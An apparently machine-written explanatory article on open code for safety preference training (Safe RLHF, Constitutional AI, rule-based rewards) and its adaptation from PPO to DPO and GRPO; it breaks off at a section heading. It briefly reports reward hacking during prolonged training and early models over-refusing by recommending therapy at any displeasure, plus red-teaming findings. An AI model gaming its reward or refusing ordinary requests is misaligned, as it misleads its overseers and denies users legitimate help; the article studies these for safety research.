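# Open code for safety-specific preference training, and what happened to it when training methods changed

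## Safety-specific preference training and what it means for its code to survive

In preference training, developers collect judgements about which of two responses to the same request is better, and they adjust a language model towards the better ones. This stage usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Safety-specific preference training is the part that deals with harm. Developers gather separate judgements, principles or rules so that a chatbot answers ordinary questions fully but declines to help with a murder. In 2023 and 2024, researchers released open code for three methods of this kind, all of which originally relied on reinforcement learning, typically with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Many developers have since adopted direct preference optimization (DPO) and then group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and code written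 for one of these algorithms must be adapted to work with the next.

### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that an annotator chose, and a response $y_l$ that the annotator rejected. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses the question of how to become a serial killer as an example. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a complete, well-organised answer. The detailed answer wins on helpfulness and the refusal on harmlessness.

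A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, $R(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that scores 2 higher than the other has about an 88% chance. Training minimises the average of $-\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$ over the dataset, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

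The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves them unchanged. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best model if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. An ordinary reward model can therefore rank the refusal against the detailed answer, but it has no fixed score below which a response is unacceptable.

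### What one blended score hides

Suppose a developer pools both kinds of label into a single dataset. The serial-killer pair now occurs twice, with opposite winners, and the loss is lowest when the two responses get the same score. If 60% of the labels favour the detailed answer, the best-fitting score gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4, in its favour. This gap reflects the mix of labels and doesn't show which response was dangerous. Subtracting a harm score from a helpfulness score at a fixed rate has a similar defect. A response with helpfulness 3 and harm 2 gets the same total as one with helpfulness 1 and harm 0, so the training algorithm treats them as equally good.

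Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected comparisons for each quality separately and found that reward models trained mainly on one did "much worse than chance" on the other. Accuracy below chance means that the two qualities conflict, since unrelated qualities would have given accuracy near chance.

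Reward models that Bai and colleagues trained on both datasets still did well on both, and larger models did better. The prompts probably help, because the harmlessness data came from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour and a large network can learn which standard applies where. But helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted again during reinforcement learning. At an earlier stage of the project, many of the trained models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers' explanation is that refusing is easy to learn and scores very well on harmlessness, while helpfulness is harder to improve. They showed the imbalance by plotting the scores on the two kinds of prompt separately.

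*BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a safety preference dataset, provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It found no significant correlation between the learned helpfulness reward and whether annotators had labelled a response safe. A helpfulness score therefore cannot replace a safety check, whether the two qualities conflict or are only weakly related.

Three families of method make the safety standard explicit. Safe RLHF trains a separate cost model for harm and maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on the average cost. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a language model uses a short written list of principles, the constitution, to criticise and revise its own responses and then to rank pairs of them. The constitution makes explicit where the harmlessness labels come from, but the method still ends in one blended reward model, which mixes these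 machine labels with human labels for helpfulness. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to judge short yes-or-no statements about each response, such as "the response contains judgmental language", and adds a weighted sum of the results to a helpfulness reward.

### PPO, DPO and GRPO

A reward model only scores. Some further algorithm has to change the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy and writes $\pi_\theta$.

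In PPO the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of the tokens (word fragments) in responses that turned out better than expected. A second network, the critic, supplies the expectation. The advantage $A_t$ is, roughly, the amount by which the result beat the critic's prediction at token $t$. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives the quantity that PPO maximises at each token as

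$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the responses, and clipping removes any gain from moving a token's probability much further than $\varepsilon$ in one round. If the critic predicts a score of 0.2 on the serial-killer question and the refusal scores 0.9, the advantage is about 0.7, so the refusal becomes more likely.

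PPO for language models also needs a brake, because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. The usual brake is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$r_t = R_t - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model's score $R_t$ is usually applied only at the last token.

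This kind of training takes a lot of computation. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a training toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA in which PPO runs four models: the policy, the reference, the critic and the reward model. In one timed run, with a policy and a critic of 70 billion parameters each, a training step took 53.7 seconds, including 35.8 seconds to generate responses. A PPO codebase therefore contains a good deal of code for generating text and coordinating networks, and a separate cost model adds at least one more network.

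DPO does away with most of that machinery by a piece of algebra. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same goal as PPO, high reward with a KL penalty, whose exact solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response and is too expensive to estimate in practice. Solving for the reward gives $R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Both responses in a pair share the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss that remains needs only the policy and the reference. Let $s_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the amount by which the policy's log-probability for a response exceeds the reference's. The loss is then

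$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

DPO training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, giving most weight to pairs that the current model orders wrongly. It needs no separate reward model or critic, and the model doesn't have to generate responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO was at least as good as PPO for controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. However, each pair must have one preferred response. For the serial-killer question, a developer has to pick either the refusal or the detailed answer, and the loss cannot use the other label.

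GRPO goes back to generating responses but drops the critic. For each prompt the policy produces a group of $G$ responses with scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and the group itself serves as the baseline:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Four responses to the serial-killer question might include two refusals that score 1 and two detailed answers that score 0. The mean and standard deviation of the scores are then both 0.5, so every token of the refusals gets an advantage of $+1$ and every token of the detailed answers gets $-1$. If all four responses refuse and score the same, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

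In *DeepSeekMath*, the researchers sampled 64 responses per question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, because the advantage depends entirely on the other responses in the group. In return, developers save the memory that the critic would have occupied. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) calls GRPO the dominant critic-free approach.

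### Idea, data, trained models and code

A published method leaves behind an idea, a dataset, some trained models and some code, and these age at different speeds.

The idea behind Safe RLHF, meaning its equations and arguments such as the one for giving harm its own cost and limit, can stay influential even if nobody uses the original software. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists three methods that descend from Safe RLHF: HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO turns the problem into supervised learning. The paper's own method applies the trade-off between helpfulness and harm while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights. These methods are good evidence that the idea has survived, but they don't show that anyone still runs the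 2023 code.

Preference data is easy to reuse because each pair is just text with labels, but what the labels mean depends on the dataset's conventions. Bai, Jones and colleagues had annotators pick the *more* harmful response in their harmlessness task. In the harmlessness dataset of Dai and colleagues, $y_w$ also stands for the more harmful response, because the cost model should score it higher. A developer who passed such pairs to a DPO trainer without swapping the labels would train the model towards the detailed answer to the serial-killer question, and the software would report no error.

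A trained reward or cost model is a file of weights, and people can use it to score text without its training code. Its scores depend on the text it was trained on. Bai, Jones and colleagues took nearly all their comparisons from models of 52 billion parameters, and they report that the output of much smaller models tended to be unlike the text their reward models were trained on. Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model from 2023. A cost model trained on such responses may well give inaccurate scores to the long output of a current reasoning model, even though the file still loads.

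Code is the most fragile of the four. It needs particular versions of particular libraries, and it also assumes a training algorithm.

### Code that installs and no longer does its job

Safe RLHF checks the average cost of fresh responses against its limit and adjusts a weight on the cost accordingly. DPO generates no fresh responses during training, so it has no current average to check. A developer can still use the cost model before training to choose the preferred response in each pair. The program will then run and the loss will fall, but nothing in the loop measures whether the current model stays within the limit. Scored rules have the same problem, because the grader has to assess what the model has just written. A constitution is easier to use with DPO because its ranking step produces preference pairs, which DPO takes directly.

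GRPO once again provides fresh responses to score, but Girgis and colleagues found that dividing by the group's spread can distort the balance between reward and cost. The reward itself may also change. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on their rules so that the rules and a learned helpfulness score would together rank responses correctly. If a developer replaces that score with a check that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, there is no reason to expect the old weights to be the right size.

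### Maintained, ported, reimplemented, stranded

A working installation, then, is too weak a test of survival. Four terms separate the possible outcomes.

| Status | Meaning | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintained | The original repository still receives the fixes that keep the method running | Commits to the training code and merged fixes within the past year |
| Ported | A working version in a different framework or algorithm keeps the method's defining part | Documentation and code of the new version; papers that report training with it |
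| Reimplemented | Someone has written the method afresh from its published description | A separate codebase that follows the paper and does not build on the original files |
| Stranded | The code is unmaintained, has no port, and depends on software no longer in ordinary use | A silent or archived repository, a search that turns up no port, and notices that the software it needs has been retired |

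A version can be both "reimplemented", which describes how people made the code, and "ported", which describes what the code preserves. Safe RLHF is defined by a learned cost with a limit and a weight that responds to that cost. A version with a fixed penalty is a simpler method under the same name. Constitutional AI is defined by using written principles to produce revisions or labels, and rule-based rewards are defined by computing a reward from judgements on short statements.

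Treating a project as unmaintained after a year without commits is a convention, which *Is this GitHub Project Maintained?* (2020) attributes to earlier studies. The "Maintained" check in the OpenSSF Scorecard, a security rating for open-source projects, covers only the past 90 days of commits and issue activity, and *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard for GitHub Repositories* (2026) criticises it as a snapshot. *MALTA* (2026) compares 18 months of activity with the 24 months before them and counts unresolved pull requests (proposed changes) as well as merged ones, but still presents its score as an estimate of how likely maintenance is. Any of these measures can mislead, because finished research code may need no commits for a year, and all the commits in a busy repository may be for another method it contains.

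Labels and notices about a project's status need checking by hand. *Is this GitHub Project Maintained?* searched the README files of 5,783 projects for sentences that suggest abandonment and found them in 451. Manual reading confirmed that the sentence described the project's status in only 112 of those files. Most of the others announced the retirement of a single function or class. An "active" label is even weaker evidence, because under the Python Packaging User Guide's *Project Status Markers* a package counts as active unless someone has marked it otherwise.

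A paper is strong evidence that the code survived, at least until the date of the experiment, if it reports results from a model that the researchers trained with the released repository. A citation of Safe RLHF is evidence only that the idea survived. "Stranded" is the hardest of the four terms to establish because it depends partly on not finding a working port. A company may keep one on its own servers, so the term can only describe public code.

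## Safe RLHF in 2023: a separate cost model and a Lagrange multiplier

Safe RLHF combines preference training with safe reinforcement learning, a field that works mostly on robots and other control problems. In safe reinforcement learning, an agent maximises its reward while keeping a measured cost, such as the number of collisions, under a limit. A programmer can count a simulated robot's collisions, but nobody has a formula for how harmful a paragraph is, so Dai and colleagues at Peking University learned the cost from human judgements and then applied a standard constrained algorithm.

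### Separate questions for annotators

An annotator first reads a prompt and one response and decides whether the exchange is safe. The guidelines list 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm, and an exchange counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. The annotator then compares two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each pair of responses therefore has two preferences, which may conflict, and a safety label for each response, which may be the same for both.

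People don't find it easy to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Dai and colleagues learned this in early talks with the annotation company and wrote two guides with worked examples. The company tested about 200 candidates and kept 70, each of whom had matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time.

To test whether asking about helpfulness and safety separately helped, the researchers also had workers label the first round's responses with a single overall preference. Workers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on overall preference. In spot checks, their agreement with the researchers was at least 90% on the separate questions and below 80% on the overall one. The separate questions were therefore easier to answer consistently, although workers still disagreed on about a third of the safety judgements.

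### The cost loss and its zero point

The reward model learns from the helpfulness pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The cost model has the same design. Both start from LLaMA-7B, the Meta model on which Alpaca is based, with a new output layer that gives a single number. But the cost model's loss has an extra term:

$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

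Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response, and the label $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one. The comparison term, on the left, pushes the cost of the more harmful response above that of the other. The classification term, on the right, pushes the cost of every unsafe response above zero and the cost of every safe response below zero.

The comparison term depends only on the difference between two costs, so it can't fix a zero point. Suppose the cost model gives the detailed serial-killer answer a cost of 3 and the refusal a cost of −1. The comparison term contributes $-\log\sigma(4)$, or about 0.02, and the classification term contributes $-\log\sigma(3)-\log\sigma(1)$, or about 0.36. If we add 10 to both costs, the comparison term is still 0.02, but the classification term rises to about 9. Nearly all of that comes from the refusal, whose cost of 9 is now on the unsafe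 side of zero, so training will pull the costs back down.

Dai and colleagues explain the extra term by imagining a response $y_0$ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. An unsafe response should beat $y_0$ in a contest for harmfulness, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of that as

$$P(y\succ y_0\mid x)=\sigma\big(C(x,y)-C(x,y_0)\big)=\sigma\big(C(x,y)\big)$$

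For a safe response, $y_0$ should win, which has probability $\sigma(-C(x,y))$. The classification term consists of these two expressions. Each safety label therefore works as an additional comparison with $y_0$, a response that nobody has to write.

The labels supply information that most of the comparisons lack. In the first round, 13,687 of the 31,335 response pairs contained two unsafe responses and 12,811 contained two safe ones. Only 4,837 pairs, about 15%, contained one of each.

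Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary preference model on the first round's harmlessness comparisons, without the classification term. It ranked 69.5% of test pairs correctly, but its scores predicted only 55.4% of the safety labels correctly, in a round where about half the responses were unsafe. The full cost model ranked 74.5% of pairs and predicted 95.6% of labels correctly. In later rounds, its label accuracy was about 85%.

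The comparisons also matter, since harmlessness improved much less when the researchers instead used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost. Their explanation is that the comparisons give training a direction and the labels give it a threshold.

### The limit on cost and the multiplier

Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning has no simple way to enforce this for all possible responses, so Dai and colleagues settled for a limit on the average:

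$$\max_\theta\ \mathcal{J}_R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{J}_C(\theta)\le 0,\qquad \mathcal{J}_R=\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)],\quad \mathcal{J}_C=\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d$$

The developer chooses the margin $d$. It was 0 in the first round and 3 in the other two, so the average cost in those two rounds had to be −3 or lower. A model can meet a limit on the average and still give a few very harmful responses if most of its responses are harmless. Later methods address this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also has no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit.

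A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[-\mathcal{J}_R(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{J}_C(\theta)\big]$$

The multiplier is a price on harm. While the average cost is over the limit, $\mathcal{J}_C$ is positive and $\lambda$ rises, so each unit of cost weighs more heavily against helpfulness. Once the average is under the limit, $\lambda$ falls. Training alternates between a PPO update of the language model and an update of the multiplier:

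$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\mathcal{J}_C(\theta_k)$$

The estimate of $\mathcal{J}_C$ is a moving average of the cost model's recent scores, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. Updating $\ln\lambda$ keeps $\lambda$ positive. The factor $\lambda_k$ appears because the derivative of $\lambda\mathcal{J}_C$ with respect to $\ln\lambda$ is $\lambda\mathcal{J}_C$.

In the first round, $\lambda$ started at 1 and $\alpha$ was 0.01. If $\mathcal{J}_C$ is 2, one update raises $\lambda$ from 1 to about 1.02. The same violation raises a multiplier of 4 to about 4.33 but adds only 0.0002 to a multiplier of 0.1. A multiplier that has fallen close to zero therefore rises again only slowly.

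### How the multiplier changes the winner

If we leave out the critics and the KL penalty for a moment, PPO's training signal for a response is $(R-\lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$. A response with reward 3 and cost 2 scores $(3-2\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.5 at $\lambda=1$ and −1 at $\lambda=4$. We can compare it with a refusal that has reward −1 and cost −3:

| $\lambda$ | Detailed answer (reward 3, cost 2) | Refusal (reward −1, cost −3) |
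|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | −1.00 | 2.20 |

The refusal overtakes the detailed answer at $\lambda=0.8$. The rewards and costs are the same in every row, and only $\lambda$, the weight on harm, differs.

The division by $1+\lambda$ comes from the training loss in Dai and colleagues' appendix, not from the Lagrangian above. There it applies to the reward and cost losses, which PPO computes from advantages, so the scores in the table are a simplification. The division makes the weights on reward and cost, $1/(1+\lambda)$ and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, add up to 1, so a rising multiplier can't inflate the size of the updates. The sample code in *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, divides by the same quantity.

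The division also protects the KL penalty, which Dai and colleagues include in both the reward and the cost. If we write the penalty term at token $t$ as $\beta k_t$, the two signals are $\hat r_t=R_t+\beta k_t$ and $\hat c_t=C_t-\beta k_t$, and they combine to give

$$\frac{\hat r_t-\lambda\hat c_t}{1+\lambda}=\frac{R_t-\lambda C_t}{1+\lambda}+\beta k_t$$

The penalty keeps its full strength $\beta$ for any $\lambda$. A reimplementation that puts the penalty only in the reward weakens it to $\beta/(1+\lambda)$, which is a fifth of its intended strength at $\lambda=4$.

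### Two critics and six networks

Safe RLHF computes one advantage for the reward and another for the cost, so it needs a critic for each. Going by the equations, it has to keep six networks in memory during training (the language model, its frozen reference copy, the reward model, the cost model and the two critics), while ordinary PPO needs four.

The language model, the reward model and the cost model each have 7 billion parameters. If the critics are the same size, the weights take up about 84 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, not counting gradients or optimiser state. Dai and colleagues used a server with eight 80-gigabyte NVIDIA A800 cards.

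The printed cost loss needs care when reimplemented. PPO's clipping takes the smaller of two quantities because PPO maximizes the result. Dai and colleagues use the same minimum for the cost loss, although training should make the cost small. Taken literally, their formula reverses the purpose of clipping. It stops correcting a harmful token once that token has become much more likely, and it sets no bound on the update once the token has become much less likely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) avoids the problem by combining the two advantages into $A^R-\lambda A^C$ and clipping the result once.

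### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca-7B as the starting model partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. In each round they sampled three to six responses per prompt, had annotators label the pairs, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained version of PPO. They also added a loss that kept training the model on Alpaca's original example answers. They named the resulting models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

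Before the second and third rounds, the researchers attacked the latest model, a practice called red-teaming, and added 464 and then 636 red-teaming prompts to the training mix. Beaver-v1 declined to name the ideal murder weapon but still discussed knives and guns, and it wrote a Python program that judged government officials by race. Beaver-v2 listed the advantages of restricting access to education. Harmful material became harder to find as training went on. Pairs with two unsafe responses fell from 13,687 in the first round to 1,973 in the third, although the third round had more pairs overall.

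Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. The win rates below are calculated from Beaver-v3's Elo gains over Alpaca-7B, assuming the usual Elo scale.

| Judge | Helpfulness gain | Implied win rate | Harmlessness gain | Implied win rate |
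|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | +364 | 89% | +238 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | +245 | 80% | +268 | 82% |

These are large gains on both qualities, and the two kinds of judge agree on the direction. But the gains reflect the whole procedure, including three rounds of new labels and two rounds of red-teaming, so they don't show how much the multiplier contributed.

The team assembled the evaluation set from prompts written for the 14 harm categories, public prompts kept out of training, and a tenth of the red-team prompts. Because much of the set concerns safety, the 2.45% does not estimate how often Beaver-v3 would cause harm in ordinary use, and the results provide little evidence about over-refusal on everyday questions.

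Prolonged training against the same reward and cost models easily leads to reward hacking, in which scores rise but responses don't improve. To choose when to stop, the researchers compared models from different training steps on a small human-rated test and kept the good ones. They did this for every algorithm they compared.

### Fixed weights and a single reward

Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by comparing Safe RLHF with models trained on the blended score $R-\nu C$, with $\nu$ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still improved the models less than Safe RLHF did.

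At any moment, Safe RLHF optimises the same mixture as a fixed weight of $\nu=\lambda$. If the multiplier settled at 1.4, say, and training ran to completion, a fixed weight of 1.4 should produce a similar model. Safe RLHF might have outperformed the fixed weights because it found a good weight that the researchers hadn't tried, as they tested nothing between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5.

It might also have won because the weight changed during training, which I find quite plausible. The training curve for Beaver-v1 covers only about 300 steps. A model that starts out unsafe half the time can benefit from a heavy penalty on harm early on and a lighter one later, which a constant weight can't provide. Dai and colleagues report something similar across rounds. By the third, the model was safe enough that training mostly preserved its harmlessness instead of increasing it.

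Either way, the developer sets a limit on cost instead of guessing how to weigh helpfulness against harm. But a cost of −3 is meaningful only relative to a particular cost model, so a developer who trains a new one can't assume that the old limit is equally strict.

The researchers also ran ordinary PPO on the single overall preferences from the first round. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This comparison changes both the labels and the algorithm, so it supports the method as a whole rather than either change alone.

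### What the team released

The files submitted with the conference paper cover supervised fine-tuning, reward and cost model training, constrained reinforcement learning, and the PPO and fixed-weight baselines. They also include the preference data from all three rounds (about 95,000 response pairs) and the evaluation prompts and results.

PKU-Alignment's project website, *Constrained Value-Aligned LLM via Safe RLHF*, lists LLaMA and OPT, both Meta models, among the supported base models. The framework runs on DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training large models. Its developers compared it with trlX, DeepSpeed-Chat and Colossal-AI, three other open RLHF frameworks of the time, and described theirs as the first to cover every stage from fine-tuning to evaluation and the first to use safety preferences in RLHF. They published a sample of 10,000 labelled instances, announced a dataset of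 up to a million pairs, and asked people to apply for the complete version.

PKU-Alignment also released trained models, including the starting point, *alpaca-7b-reproduced*. The first round's cost model is *Beaver's Cost Model*, and those from the later rounds are *beaver-7b-v2.0-cost* and *beaver-7b-v3.0-cost*. *beaver-7b-unified-cost* is the kind of model the researchers trained on data from all three rounds to score every Beaver model by one standard. The project also provides reward models.

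The first cost model has a non-commercial licence. In the usage example on its model card, a friendly reply to "hello" gets a cost of −10.75, far on the safe side of zero. Scoring text doesn't require the training loop, but the documented method loads the weights through the project's `safe_rlhf` package.

The data may be the most valuable part of the release, because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Each round took about two weeks of annotation and a week of quality control, followed by only 10 to 20 hours of training. The annotation cost about $70,000 in total, and the training equipment cost about $120,000.

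PKU-Alignment argued in 2023 that machine labels should only supplement human ones, although a language model could have supplied them at a much lower cost. Its reasons were that even GPT-4 produced biased and unsafe output, that language models might not understand local customs or issues sensitive to minorities, and that models with safety training often refused to discuss the material that needed labels.

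### Starting value and learning rate

Safe RLHF replaces the fixed weight with three settings: the limit, the multiplier's starting value and its learning rate. Dai and colleagues changed them between rounds.

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost ($-d$) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting value of $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate $\alpha$ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

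OmniSafe's documentation describes Lagrangian methods as sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may exceed the cost limit. Different tasks need different settings, and developers often struggle to find a compromise.

The earlier example illustrates how this could happen in a chatbot. At $\lambda=4$, the refusal scores 3.2 points higher than the detailed answer. A model trained with $\lambda$ that high from the start may learn to refuse almost everything, leaving PPO few helpful answers to reinforce when $\lambda$ falls. With $\lambda$ close to zero, the detailed answer scores higher, and PPO will keep reinforcing harmful answers until $\lambda$ has risen enough, which happens slowly because the update is logarithmic.

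OmniSafe gives a simpler update, in which $\eta$ is the learning rate and $d$ is the limit itself, not a margin as in Safe RLHF:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(\lambda_k+\eta\,(\mathcal{J}_C-d),\,0\big)$$

This multiplier can reach exactly zero, and it moves away from zero as quickly as from any other value. But both updates accumulate past violations, which causes overshoot. The multiplier keeps growing as long as the cost is over the limit, so it is at its highest when the cost reaches the limit. The cost then falls well below the limit, the multiplier shrinks, and the cost can drift back up.

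Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized the plain update as integral control. They added a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing. These terms damped the oscillation and made the results less sensitive to the settings. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found, in a sensitivity study on simulated driving tasks, that the multiplier's learning rate strongly affected Lagrangian methods and that an oscillating multiplier visibly disturbed training. Work on the problem continued with *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), which proposes another controller that includes the plain update and Stooke and colleagues' version as special cases.

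All of this evidence comes from simulated robots and vehicles. Dai and colleagues tested different cost models and fixed weights, but their comparisons don't vary the multiplier's starting value or learning rate. Language model training uses the same mechanism, so it is probably somewhat sensitive to these settings too, but it is hard to guess how much from robot simulations.

### A re-run in 2026

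Li and colleagues returned to Safe RLHF because they suspected a flaw in its cost model. The classification term determines the sign of each cost, but the limit applies to the average cost, which also depends on how large the costs are. Suppose the cost model correctly gives nine responses a cost of −1, but gives a tenth a cost of 5 when its true cost is 20. All the signs are correct, and so is the ranking. But the learned average is −0.4, which meets a limit of zero, while the true average is 1.1, which exceeds it.

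Li and colleagues argue that Bradley–Terry models tend to produce symmetrical cost distributions, while real costs often include a few extreme values. They tested this on simulated robots from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), where the true cost is known. With a Safe RLHF-style cost model, the true cost exceeded the limit in five of six tasks. In a navigation task with a limit of 20, it reached 27, although the learned cost was almost exactly at its own limit. To fix this, they push the costs of unsafe examples above a positive margin during training, rather than just above zero.

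Li and colleagues say the extreme costs arise because one accident often leads a robot into another. A chatbot's response gets a single score, so the robot results may not fully carry over to chatbots. They therefore also ran a small language experiment, using the original Safe RLHF code and data with Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and much smaller Meta model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses.

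| Measure | PPO | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness win rate | 60.7% | 76.5% |
| Helpfulness win rate | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Average reward | 2.78 | 4.05 |
| Average cost | −0.57 | −2.97 |

Li and colleagues' own method had win rates of 82.1% on harmlessness and 80.7% on helpfulness. In the re-run, the 2023 code could still train a model released in 2024, and Safe RLHF again gave safer responses than PPO on reward alone. But the researchers call the experiment preliminary and don't say which model the win rates are measured against.

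Most surprisingly, Safe RLHF also did better on helpfulness. If safety and helpfulness always conflicted, a safety limit should have made the model less helpful. Dai and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2023, when both Elo ratings rose. But their fixed-weight runs showed a clear conflict at extreme weights, and for questions like the serial-killer one, a more helpful answer is also more harmful.

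I think these findings fit together if the conflict is confined to certain prompts and becomes severe only when training heavily favors one quality. Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-1B started out weak, so they had plenty of room to improve on both qualities. The judge may also have contributed, because a language model with its own safety training might rate a polite refusal as more helpful than a dangerous answer. We can't infer much from either experiment about a model that already answers well and rarely causes harm, where any remaining conflict would be easier to see.

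PPO's lower average reward is a reason for caution about the re-run. A limit on cost can only rule out some of the models PPO could produce, so it can't raise the highest attainable reward. The lower reward therefore suggests that PPO's run fell short of the best possible result, because of its settings, its length or chance. Some of Safe RLHF's advantage in helpfulness may come from that shortfall.

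The multiplier is a better measure of the conflict. In a well-behaved constrained problem, its final value equals the reward lost by reducing average cost by one more unit. PPO's average cost in the re-run was already below zero, so a limit of zero would have had almost no effect on reward, and the multiplier would have moved towards zero. Training the same model under a series of stricter limits, and recording the multiplier's final value each time, would show where greater safety starts to reduce helpfulness and by how much.

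## Open reproductions of constitutional AI from 2024 onward

The human labels for Safe RLHF cost about $70,000. Constitutional AI needs no human labels for harm because a language model applies the written principles, which makes the method attractive to developers with small budgets. But Anthropic gave them less to build on than PKU-Alignment did. The repository for *Constitutional AI* contains the paper's principles, example prompts, test questions and sample responses, but no training code. Every open version is therefore a reimplementation, and its developers had to decide how much of a long procedure to keep.

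### Anthropic's two stages

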